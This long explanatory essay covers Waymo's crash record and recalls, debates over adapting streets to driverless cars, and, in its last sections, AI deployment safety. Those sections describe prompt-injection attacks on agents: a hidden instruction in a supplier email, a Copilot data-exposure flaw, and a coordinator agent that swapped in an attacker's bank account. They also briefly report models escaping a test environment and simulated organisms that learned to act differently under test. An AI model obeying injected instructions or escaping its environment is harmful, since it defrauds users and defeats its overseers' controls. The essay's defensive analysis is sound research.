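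IIHS classified the crashes itself but relied on Waymo for the mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise's vehicles and 10 by Zoox's, but could not calculate a rate for either. IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

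### Which safeguard deserves the credit?

These crash rates reflect the combined effect of the driving software, the restricted domain, the backup hardware and the remote staff, so a low rate could come from any of them.

The restrictions probably explain only a small part of the reduction. Waymo's benchmark already leaves out freeways and is adjusted to match where the taxis drive. It does include human crashes in extreme weather, when Waymo suspends service. But even if a quarter of the benchmark's injury crashes happened in conditions that Waymo avoids, excluding those crashes would still leave Waymo's cars with about 76% fewer. The restrictions mainly limit where the result applies, because a low crash rate on mapped city streets is not evidence about freeways or snow.

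The types of crash point to better driving.

| Type of injury crash | Benchmark predicts | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

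The reduction in Waymo's crashes varies by type, whereas easier driving conditions alone would probably have reduced every type by a similar amount. The reduction is largest for single-vehicle crashes, where there is no other driver to blame. It is smallest in the table for rear-end crashes, where a careful driver can do little about a car approaching too fast from behind. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, so some of the 88 may be its own mistakes, or cases where its car braked unexpectedly.

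Remote staff react too slowly to have directly prevented many of these crashes, although they may keep cars out of some confusing situations. Backup brakes help only when the main brakes fail, and brake failure causes few ordinary crashes. Even without unusual driving skill, a program that keeps to the speed limit can avoid many of the crashes that people cause by speeding, drinking or looking at a phone.

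Little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo's taxis and human-driven cars comes from the taxis being newer. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021.

Other comparisons would better separate the effects of environment, procedures and redundancy. Human taxi drivers working the same streets at the same hours would be a fairer benchmark, but Waymo knows of no public data on their crashes and mileage. If Cruise had published its driverless mileage, researchers could have compared its driving program with Waymo's in San Francisco, where both had remote staff and a restricted domain.

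Waymo could also introduce each new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of cars at different times, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist. Injuries are now so rare that such a test would take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a safeguard that halves the injury crash rate, Waymo would need about 70 million miles with the safeguard and 70 million without it. For a safeguard that cuts the rate by 20%, it would need more than 500 million miles of each. A test that counted traffic violations and near misses would be quicker because they are more common.

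Some hazards also don't show up in crash rates. Waymo has issued recalls over how its cars drove around school buses and closed freeway lanes, and it reported no collisions in either case. In a recall, the company formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and its planned remedy, which rarely requires taking the cars to a garage and can be new software or new limits on where they drive.

### A software fix for school buses

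American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. Waymo's software is also designed to avoid holding up buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a new software version, which reached most of Waymo's cars in mid-September 2025, changed how they predict the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations resulting from this fault.

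Waymo's engineers found the cause of the illegal school bus passing in October and installed a fix in all affected cars between November 5 and 17. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were picking up and dropping off children. According to The Robot Report, the district said that five violations had happened after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service.

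The violations continued, including the case in which a remote worker gave a car incorrect information. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) reports that on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past, so the backup undid a correct decision. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so the car would have been safer than those drivers if it had not requested help.

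In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the violations it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports.

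NHTSA's count shows that the software fix did not remove the hazard, and at least one later violation had a cause that the fix did not address. The fix may still have reduced the rate of violations. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA may have counted over a longer period afterwards. If, for example, there were 10 violations in the two months before and 15 in the six months after, the monthly rate would have halved even though most violations came later.

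### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo tried to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes with a combination of software, procedures and restrictions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains the 13 incidents of spring 2026. Cars in Phoenix entered planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Some had not recognised the construction zone, and others had given too much weight to avoiding another hazard.

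The incidents came in batches because every car runs the same program. If one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same, which makes this a common-cause failure across the fleet. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but seven of them would rarely make the same mistake on the same day.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again. On June 16 it began installing software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. It also improved its procedures for planned closures and made more remote assistance available. Cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

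These measures were not enough. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and another three on November 9. Because Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether the rate had fallen since the spring.

California's order took effect on November 11. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the workers and equipment in the construction zones. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. On November 20, Waymo announced a recall of its whole fleet. Its remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways in every city.

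Freeway service had not resumed by November 30, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no date for a decision. Waymo had offered freeway service in five of its 15 metropolitan areas, so the other ten were unaffected. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

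### Flooded roads

The flooding recall shows how quickly a company can restrict its cars. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but drove in. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When Waymo filed the recall on May 6, it was still developing a final remedy for the 3,791 cars.

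This restriction is less reliable than the one on freeways, because maps do not show flooding and the weather rules protect the car only if someone anticipates it.

### What a restriction costs

| Hazard | Response | How fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Software | About two months after the fault spread | Violations continued |
| Closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | Temporary withdrawal, then software and procedures | Withdrawal within a day, software in about six weeks | 11 more incidents in October and November |
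| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Withdrawal from all freeways | Within about two weeks of the November 5 incident | No driverless freeway trips |
| Flooded roads | Limits on location and weather | The same day | Depends on anticipating the flood |

In these cases, restrictions worked faster than software fixes and did not require engineers to understand the fault first. But recalls over-represent software fixes that failed, because a fix that works does not lead to a second recall. In 2025, for instance, Waymo recalled its cars over collisions with gates and chains, and the remedy was new software.

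A restriction can also make travel less safe if passengers switch to something more dangerous. By Waymo's figures, moving a million miles of city trips from its taxis to human drivers would add about three injury crashes. This objection to restrictions grows stronger as the driving software improves. Austin's request would have stopped the service for part of every school day, so it might have caused some injuries while preventing others. A narrower rule, such as keeping the cars off streets with school bus stops during those hours, would have avoided most of the added risk.

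The objection is weaker for freeways. Waymo has published no comparison with human drivers there, so nobody outside the company can say whether its cars are safer than the human-driven cars that replace them. A single car entering a construction zone at speed could also kill several workers. California's ban therefore seems justified on the available evidence, even though it moves trips onto city streets.

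The ban also makes it harder to collect the evidence needed to lift it. Suppose the cars used to enter a closed lane once per million freeway miles. To show with 95% confidence that new software had cut the rate to once per ten million, Waymo would have to drive about 30 million freeway miles without an incident, all with a specialist at the wheel. Testing with staged closures on a track would be much faster, since 300 in a row without a mistake would show a failure rate below 1%. But that result would apply to real roads only if the staged closures were as varied and confusing as those road crews set up at night.

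## Should streets and road users adapt to driverless cars?

Developers would need less of this testing if streets, and the people on them, were more predictable. In 2018 a reporter for The Verge asked Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose fund had invested in a driverless-car company, whether a driverless car could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many could handle one at a crosswalk, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be dangerous in any case. Instead of solving that problem with AI, he said, developers should work with governments to ask people to be "lawful and considerate", because safety "isn't just about the quality of the AI technology".

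The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, replied that this abandoned the original promise that the cars would fit into existing roads and eliminate traffic deaths. He added sarcastically that if governments could change everyone's behaviour, they should do it now and prevent the 35,000 deaths a year on American roads, for instance by asking people not to drive drunk. The serious argument behind this is that if people can learn to behave more safely on the street, human-driven cars will also hit fewer of them, so a developer cannot count that improvement as a benefit of driverless cars.

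Ng answered in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that people have always adapted to new kinds of transport, for example by learning to keep off railway tracks and to drive carefully near school buses because children may run out. But trains still kill hundreds of trespassers a year in the United States, and five human drivers illegally passed the same school bus in Austin that a Waymo car passed. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that Ng was changing the goal, and that if cars are safe only when kept apart from everyone else, trains already serve that purpose. Waymo and Uber told the newspaper that they wanted cars that could handle the world as it is.

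Brooks and Ng disagreed less than this exchange suggests. In a comment under the post, Brooks wrote that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, but over decades. The dispute also mixed changing the street, which is usually an engineering control, with asking people to behave differently, which is an administrative control and ranks lower in the hierarchy of controls. In Tempe, removing the brick path that looked like a place to cross, or building a proper crossing there, would probably have protected pedestrians better than another sign.

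### Roads that send data to cars

China has the largest programme for adapting roads, which it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration. Cameras and radars at a junction detect the traffic, a roadside computer calculates where everything is, and a radio unit sends the result to passing cars. A car can then receive a warning about a cyclist behind a bus before its own sensors detect them. A central system combines the data from many junctions. In July 2024 the industry ministry announced trials in 20 cities.

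The equipment for one junction costs up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), and the total with software and maintenance is more than 1 million yuan, according to an industry employee quoted by Liu, Qin and Ding (2024) in *In Depth*. Yicai Global's *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan Likely to Cost USD376 Billion* gives an industry estimate of 2.7 trillion yuan for the national plan, which is eventually meant to cover more than 5.4 million kilometres of road.

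Whether equipping a junction is worth that much depends on how many cars can receive its messages. Suppose the equipment costs 1 million yuan over ten years and 20,000 vehicles cross the junction every day. If all of them used the data, the equipment would cost 0.014 yuan per crossing. If only 4% did, it would cost 0.34 yuan for each crossing that used the data, or about 7 yuan (nearly a dollar) for a taxi trip through 20 such junctions.

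The actual share was around 4% in 2025, according to TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026), which forecasts about 25% by 2030 if the government tightens its requirements. Driver assistance, which can work with a car's own sensors, has spread much faster. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that 70.5% of new passenger cars had it by July 2026. Carmakers have little reason to install the radio while few junctions transmit, and cities are unlikely to see much benefit from equipping junctions until more cars can receive the signal.

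Carmakers also worry about liability, because China had no rules on who is responsible when a car crashes while using roadside data. Some engineers doubt that the data can arrive fast enough at a busy junction. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves almost three metres from its reported position during a 0.2-second delay.

By July 2026 the 20 cities had installed more than 60,000 sets of equipment, which served more than 100,000 vehicles, according to 郭 (2026), in *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点*. That is fewer than two vehicles per set if both figures are close to the true totals. Neither figure measures crashes. Some of the equipment may not be running, since an employee of a chip company told Liu and colleagues that some projects switched theirs on only for official inspections. The clearest reported benefit is to buses in Tianjin and Suzhou, where the engineer Li Keqiang says the equipment made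 them 30% more efficient and cut their power use by 10%.

### A separate lane in Michigan

The Michigan Department of Transportation wants to simplify the road as well as add equipment to it. Its *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project* describes a plan to convert the left lane in both directions along 39 miles between Ann Arbor and Detroit. Flexible posts would probably separate the lane from the others, with openings at least 2,000 feet long for merging. Poles in the median would carry cameras, radars and radios.

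Cavnue, the company developing the lane, began testing it on three miles of the road in 2024. According to Michigan Public (2024), the lane was open to all traffic except semi-trucks, and the equipment was meant to work with cars that have adaptive cruise control and lane assistance. At first the equipment sent data on traffic, potholes and obstacles to MDOT, and Axios' *First look* (2024) describes direct messages to cars as a later aim. The test was due to end in December 2025, according to MDOT's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project*. Cavnue has obtained federal environmental approval for the full 39 miles. MDOT forecasts benefits such as fewer crashes and faster detection of breakdowns, but the case for the lane still lacks a measured safety result.

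All vehicles except trucks may use the lane at first, but MDOT may reserve it for connected and automated vehicles once enough of them use it. On a road with three lanes in each direction, if automated vehicles make up 10% of the traffic, reserving one lane for them pushes the other 90% into two lanes. Each then carries 45% of the traffic instead of a third, an increase of 35%. Other drivers avoid extra crowding only if automated vehicles make up at least a third of the traffic. Crowding could also cause more crashes among ordinary cars, offsetting some of those prevented in the reserved lane.

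### Telling cars about roadworks

A digital list of roadworks is much cheaper than a new lane. A road agency publishes the location, times and affected lanes of each closure, and the car's route planner treats those lanes as unavailable. Many American agencies use a common format for this, the Work Zone Data Exchange. Agencies also need to coordinate across borders. Texas and Oklahoma have agreed to share their traffic data, according to TxDOT's *Texas and Oklahoma announce data sharing agreement*.

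An accurate list of lane closures might have prevented up to six of the 13 closed-lane incidents that led to Waymo's first freeway recall, because those six happened in planned construction zones in Phoenix. It would have helped less near San Francisco, because a list does not correct a car that gives too much weight to avoiding another hazard. It also cannot include an officer who starts directing traffic after a crash. Waymo issued a separate recall for manually directed traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

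The list will also have gaps. Suppose a car fails to recognise one closure in 100 and the list omits one in ten. If these failures are independent, the car enters a closed lane once in 1,000 closures. But many of the omitted closures are probably ones that crews set up in a hurry, and these may also be the hardest to recognise. If the car misses 5% of the omitted closures, it enters a closed lane once in 200 closures, so the list halves the number of dangerous entries instead of cutting it by 90%.

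Engineers can keep a list of lane closures from making the car less safe by letting it add caution but never remove any. The car should stay out of any lane listed as closed and still treat every other lane as possibly closed. If the software treats a missing entry as evidence that the lane is open, an omission can be more dangerous than having no list. Outdated entries are less serious because they only cause detours, though a company whose cars make too many pointless detours may be tempted to ignore the list. A transmitter on the road crew's truck would help with both errors, since the crew could switch it on when closing the lane and off when leaving.

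### What happened when cars first arrived

Americans have already changed their behaviour once to make room for cars. Before the 1920s, people walked, played and sold goods in city streets. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, an article by the social scientist Jack Stilgoe in *Issues in Science and Technology*, summarises the historian Peter Norton's account of what followed. The car industry argued that the benefits of cars justified rebuilding cities around them. Schools, led by the American Automobile Association, taught children the new rules. People on foot came to be called "pedestrians", or "jaywalkers" if they broke the rules. "Jay" was slang for an ignorant country person.

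Cities had considered changing the car instead. In 1923, more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a device that would stop cars from going faster than 25 mph. Car dealers and manufacturers campaigned against it, and voters rejected it.

The number of lives saved by the jaywalking rules is hard to estimate because cars, roads and medicine changed at the same time. The rules did not stop people from crossing where they wanted. In recent years, drivers in the United States have killed more than 7,000 pedestrians a year, about three-quarters of them away from junctions. Some lawmakers have also decided that the rules restrict people too much. Since 2023, police in California, where Waymo runs many of its taxis, have been allowed to stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. Enforcing the rules more strictly for the sake of driverless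 cars would reverse that change.

### How people behave around driverless cars

People might also become bolder around cars that always stop. Adam Millard-Ball, a researcher in urban planning, made this argument with game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). In a simple version, crossing first saves a pedestrian time worth *g*, being hit would cost them *L*, and the car fails to stop with probability *q*. Crossing is worthwhile if

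*g > q × L*

With human drivers, *q* is high enough to make most people wait. If driverless cars make it much lower, more people will step into the road, and the cars may move slowly through busy streets.

This would offset some, but probably not all, of the safety gain. If *q* falls by 90% and three times as many people step out, the number hit still falls by 70%. The greater danger is that people will also step out in front of human-driven cars, which still make up nearly all the traffic.

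Field evidence is limited. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford University hid a driver inside a car seat costume and recorded how 67 people reacted to the apparently empty car. People managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. But first encounters do not show how people behave once they have learned that such cars always stop. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco exploited this caution by disabling driverless taxis with traffic cones placed on their bonnets.

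Waymo's cars have had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the human benchmark, which is the best evidence that pedestrians do not need to change their behavior first. If people have become bolder around its taxis, the effect has been too small to cancel the benefit. Waymo achieved this result on city streets without retraining the people who use them, though Ng was right that safety depends on more than the AI.

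### Who pays and who decides

Stilgoe expects companies to press for changes. At the 2015 Los Angeles Auto Show, a Volvo executive took the city's mayor for a drive in a prototype that lost its way because it could not detect the lane markings. "You need to paint the bloody roads here!" the executive said. Stilgoe took this as a light-hearted example of a company shifting responsibility for its technology's failure onto the public.

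Stilgoe thinks that cities rebuilding their roads with public money will be under pressure to design them for driverless cars, which would benefit the people who can afford those cars. Poorer people typically spend more time commuting, often in older cars. Developers may also be tempted to push pedestrians off the road or demand separate lanes, because that is easier than preparing their software for every unusual situation. Stilgoe therefore wants the public to decide these questions democratically, before companies settle them to suit their technical needs.

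Michigan's plan partly answers the objection about cost. Cavnue has paid for the design and permit work, MDOT expects private money to pay for construction, and a 2021 state law allows a fee for using the lane, though charging it on an interstate would need federal approval. Buses could use the lane for free. But private funding doesn't compensate drivers who lose access to a lane that used to be open to everyone. Brooks made a similar point about pedestrians, who would have to adapt even though they aren't the car companies' customers.

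City AM's *How to stop worrying about being run over by a robot car*, an opinion article, argues for the opposite approach. It says that because nobody can adequately control what each car does, cities should design spaces that minimise the risks and allow driverless cars only there. In its view, this would also settle who is accountable, because it would be whoever is responsible for the environment. That seems too simple, since if a car hits someone at one of China's equipped junctions, the fault could lie with the carmaker, the equipment supplier, the network operator or the city. Excusing the carmaker would also be a mistake, because it is usually best placed to fix the car.

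### Changes that also protect people from human drivers

Many changes to streets avoid most of these objections because they would be useful even without driverless cars. Waymo has about 4,500 cars, while Americans own more than 280 million vehicles, with an average age of over 12 years. Human drivers will therefore cause most crashes for decades. Safe System measures such as barriers and lower speeds already reduce the harm from these crashes.

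| Change | Does it protect people from human drivers? | Who gives something up? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speeds and raised crossings | Yes | Drivers lose some time |
| Separate signal phases for people on foot | Yes | Everyone may wait longer |
| Clearer lane markings | Probably, especially at night | Taxpayers |
| Digital list of roadworks | Somewhat, through navigation apps | Road crews have to keep it up to date |
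| Roadside units that send data to cars | Only if the cars can receive it | Taxpayers, if the city pays |
| Lane reserved for automated vehicles | Hardly | Drivers of other cars |
| Stricter jaywalking enforcement | Uncertain | Pedestrians |

A city can justify a raised crossing by the injuries it prevents today, whatever happens to driverless cars. The crossing also makes a driverless car's task easier by slowing it down, since a car at 30 km/h needs much less distance to stop than one at 50 km/h. Roadside units and reserved lanes are riskier because their value depends on how many suitable cars people buy and whether those cars still need help when the equipment is ready. A city can limit the loss by starting with a few junctions that have many crashes and comparing injuries there with those at similar junctions without the equipment. It can also mark reserved lanes with flexible posts,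 which are easier to remove than concrete if the lane does not help.

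## Is AI safety a property of the model or of its deployment?

A city can make a driverless car's task easier without changing the car's software. A company that uses an AI model can likewise change the conditions the model works under. It decides which files the model can open, what the model can do without permission and who checks its output. These decisions make up the model's deployment, and researchers disagree about how much of AI safety depends on them and how much on the model itself.

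### The phishing email

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. Such an email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to open a file, just as an honest manager's email could. The danger is in the file, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all.

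Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defence where the email arrives. Scanners there can examine the link or file, and they work just as well on emails that people write. A company that runs a model can also look for misuse afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this easier than judging each request as it comes in, because an account's history may contain hundreds of requests.

The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and its argument applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They also see some use in training models to refuse some requests.

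### Harm that nobody intends

Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's work to AI and reaches a similar conclusion about unintended harm. In this view, safety emerges from the model together with its operators, the people it affects and the institutions that use it, so improving the model alone cannot guarantee it. One of Dobbe's examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. A risk classification system contributed to the decisions, and its designers had not considered what a false accusation would do to a family or built in any safeguard against one.

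An invented example shows how the harm from a model's errors depends on what officials do next. Suppose that 1% of 500,000 families commit fraud and a model classifies 95% of families correctly, whether they are honest or not. It flags 4,750 of the 5,000 dishonest families, but also 24,750 honest ones. If officials demand the money back from everyone the model flags, they may ruin thousands of innocent families. If they first ask for a missing document, the honest families each lose perhaps an hour. A better model would also help, since one with 99% accuracy would flag only 4,950 honest families.

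### When is the model enough?

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. This seems right, but it leaves open how to tell which measures belong where.

One way to tell whether safety depends on the model or its deployment is to imagine the same output in different settings. An email about a deadline can be harmless or criminal, so its safety can't be judged from the text alone. But a wrong election date is wrong wherever it appears. Some gaps in a model's knowledge also persist across settings. A model that lacks the information needed to make a weapon cannot explain how to make one, whether it runs in a chatbot or on a criminal's own computer, unless someone supplies that information.

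Companies can sometimes give the system the context it lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users, for example by checking which institution they belong to. A virologist at a known laboratory could then get answers that an anonymous user could not. This works less well for phishing, since an employee of a real company can also send a dangerous file.

Focusing on deployment can also make people overlook what happens before it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to policies that mainly check a finished model before its release. A model may behave well in a test but differently afterwards. In one simulation, a researcher tested digital organisms in a separate environment and removed those that replicated faster than their parents, but the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during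 it.

Korzekwa also warns that a capable model could cause harm while still in development. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, cites such a case from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the only program that connected it to the outside. This was also a failure of the surroundings, because a laboratory is an operating environment and needs its own barriers.

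### Fences and interlocks for an AI agent

Barriers matter most for AI agents, which act through tools such as email and payment software. An agent's model receives its user's request and the contents of emails as one stream of text, so a stranger can hide an instruction in an email and the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything. A patch has since fixed the flaw.

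A small firm might use an agent to read suppliers' emails and pay about 200 invoices a month. A criminal could pose as a supplier and email the firm that the supplier's bank account has changed. The criminal could also hide a line in the email instructing any AI assistant to pay at once and forward the firm's other invoices. The firm can protect itself in six ways.

| Measure | In this firm | Harm it removes | Harm that remains |
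|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted outputs | The agent can only fill in a form with an amount and a supplier from the firm's list | Payments to strangers | Wrong amounts to real suppliers |
| Least privilege (only the permissions the job needs) | The agent cannot change the supplier list or send email | Altered bank details, leaked invoices | Misuse of the payment form |
| Isolated workspace | The agent opens attachments on a virtual computer without passwords or a network connection | Malicious software that spreads to other computers | False information in the attachment |
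| Reversible actions | The payment software waits 24 hours before it sends the money | Errors that someone notices within a day | Errors that nobody notices |
| Spending limit | $5,000 a day in total | Losses above the limit | Smaller losses that add up |
| Human approval | A manager confirms new suppliers and payments over $2,000 | Large frauds, if the manager calls the supplier on a known number | Frauds that the manager approves from habit |

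The details of each measure matter. If the limit applied to each payment instead of the daily total, a criminal could split $50,000 into 100 payments of $500. Even a daily limit allows a $25,000 loss if the firm checks its account only every five working days. The manager's approval is also a better safeguard if the agent rarely asks for it, because people who monitor a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking.

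These measures also need to be in software that the agent cannot change. Instructing the agent never to pay strangers is only an administrative control, like a sign on a power press. A form without a field for new accounts is closer to a fixed guard, because it prevents such payments even when the email has fooled the model.

### How much do permissions help?

Alhindi measured the effect of least privilege with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which some of the data contains hostile instructions. The agent ran on seL4, the kernel that engineers have proved correct, although the proofs do not cover the version used here. The agent could use every function in one condition, while in the other the kernel blocked those that the user's task did not need.

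| Result | Every function | Only the functions the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Attacks that succeeded when the attacker controlled the agent completely | almost 100% | 27% |

The kernel refused all 2,095 of the fooled model's calls to blocked functions. The loss of completed tasks was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real loss. The reduction in attacks is a best case, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from its reference solution. A firm that sets the permissions once for all future tasks would have to allow more functions.

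About half of the attacks that still succeeded used the payment function, which the task needed to pay a bill. Permission to use this function does not restrict who receives the money. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system that also checks values such as the recipient against information the user trusts. On AgentDojo, the system cut the attack success rate from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o and from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 3 and 7 percentage points, respectively.

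Firms can also divide the work among several agents. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads text from strangers, it sees private data, or it can change something or send something out. The payment agent has all three. Alhindi built a team in which one agent read the email, another checked invoices, a third approved payments and a fourth made them, under a coordinator. Each agent followed the rule, but text could still pass from one to the next.

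In 40 trials with a hostile email, the note hidden in it reached the coordinator 23 times, and 7 times the coordinator replaced the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. No money was lost, because the team had already approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the attacker. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 trials, the note never reached the coordinator. This removes the hazard, much as keeping a smaller stock of chemicals does. However, it works only for jobs that need a few fixed facts from each email, and not for jobs such as summarising complaints, where the agent has to read the emails themselves.

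### Separating commands from data

For such jobs, a different design can let an AI read hostile text without following instructions in it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, uses two models. Suppose a user asks the system to pay this week's invoice from a printing company. The privileged model receives this request and a description of the tools, but never the email containing the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount, looks up the company's account and makes the payment. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount. Ordinary software runs the program, labels every value with its source and checks the labels against the firm's policies before each action.

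If the email contains an instruction to make a second payment to another account, that instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but the model can only return a wrong amount. It cannot add a step, because the program was complete before anyone opened the email.

Policies have to deal with the wrong amount. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a rule that amounts to this:

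*whenever the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data*

Taken literally, this rule forbids the agent from paying the amount in an emailed invoice. The firm can get around this by taking the account from its supplier list and the amount from its own purchase order, so that the email is used only to identify which order to pay. CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the whole program against such rules before the first step runs. If a step breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that rule as feedback and can rewrite the plan. The check is conservative about loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

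### What the separation costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of ordinary agents, but later tests found substantial losses. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 112 professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the agent revise its plan while working, completed 59.

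Much of the loss arises because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the tools' answers. It must know in advance what form each answer will take, and it cannot change its plan because of something in an email. Stronger models seem better at planning this way. Policies add to the loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on roughly halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed, to 18 of 48.

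Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that recovers most of this loss by letting a program mark specific untrusted data as trustworthy. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file. A human clerk given the same order could make the same mistake. Tracking where the text came from could not help, because the user had told the agent to follow it.

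CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent sends a request to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues used CaMeL to protect each of three agents and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent read the database and the second summarised the result, both without obeying the instruction. But the second agent put its summary into a request to the third, which treated the whole request as a trusted command and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends commands and data through separate channels. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in a larger test of 949 attacks on each model.

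| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column is good evidence that resistance to prompt injection is partly a property of the model. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, while more than a third of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1. Flash Lite's low figure may mean only that it is too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions, since it completed just 28% of the harmless tasks. But the attacks in this test did not adapt to the model. In the test of AGENTCAP, 33% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, a closely related model, so GPT-5.5's perfect resistance on one benchmark is weak grounds for giving an agent access to a bank account.

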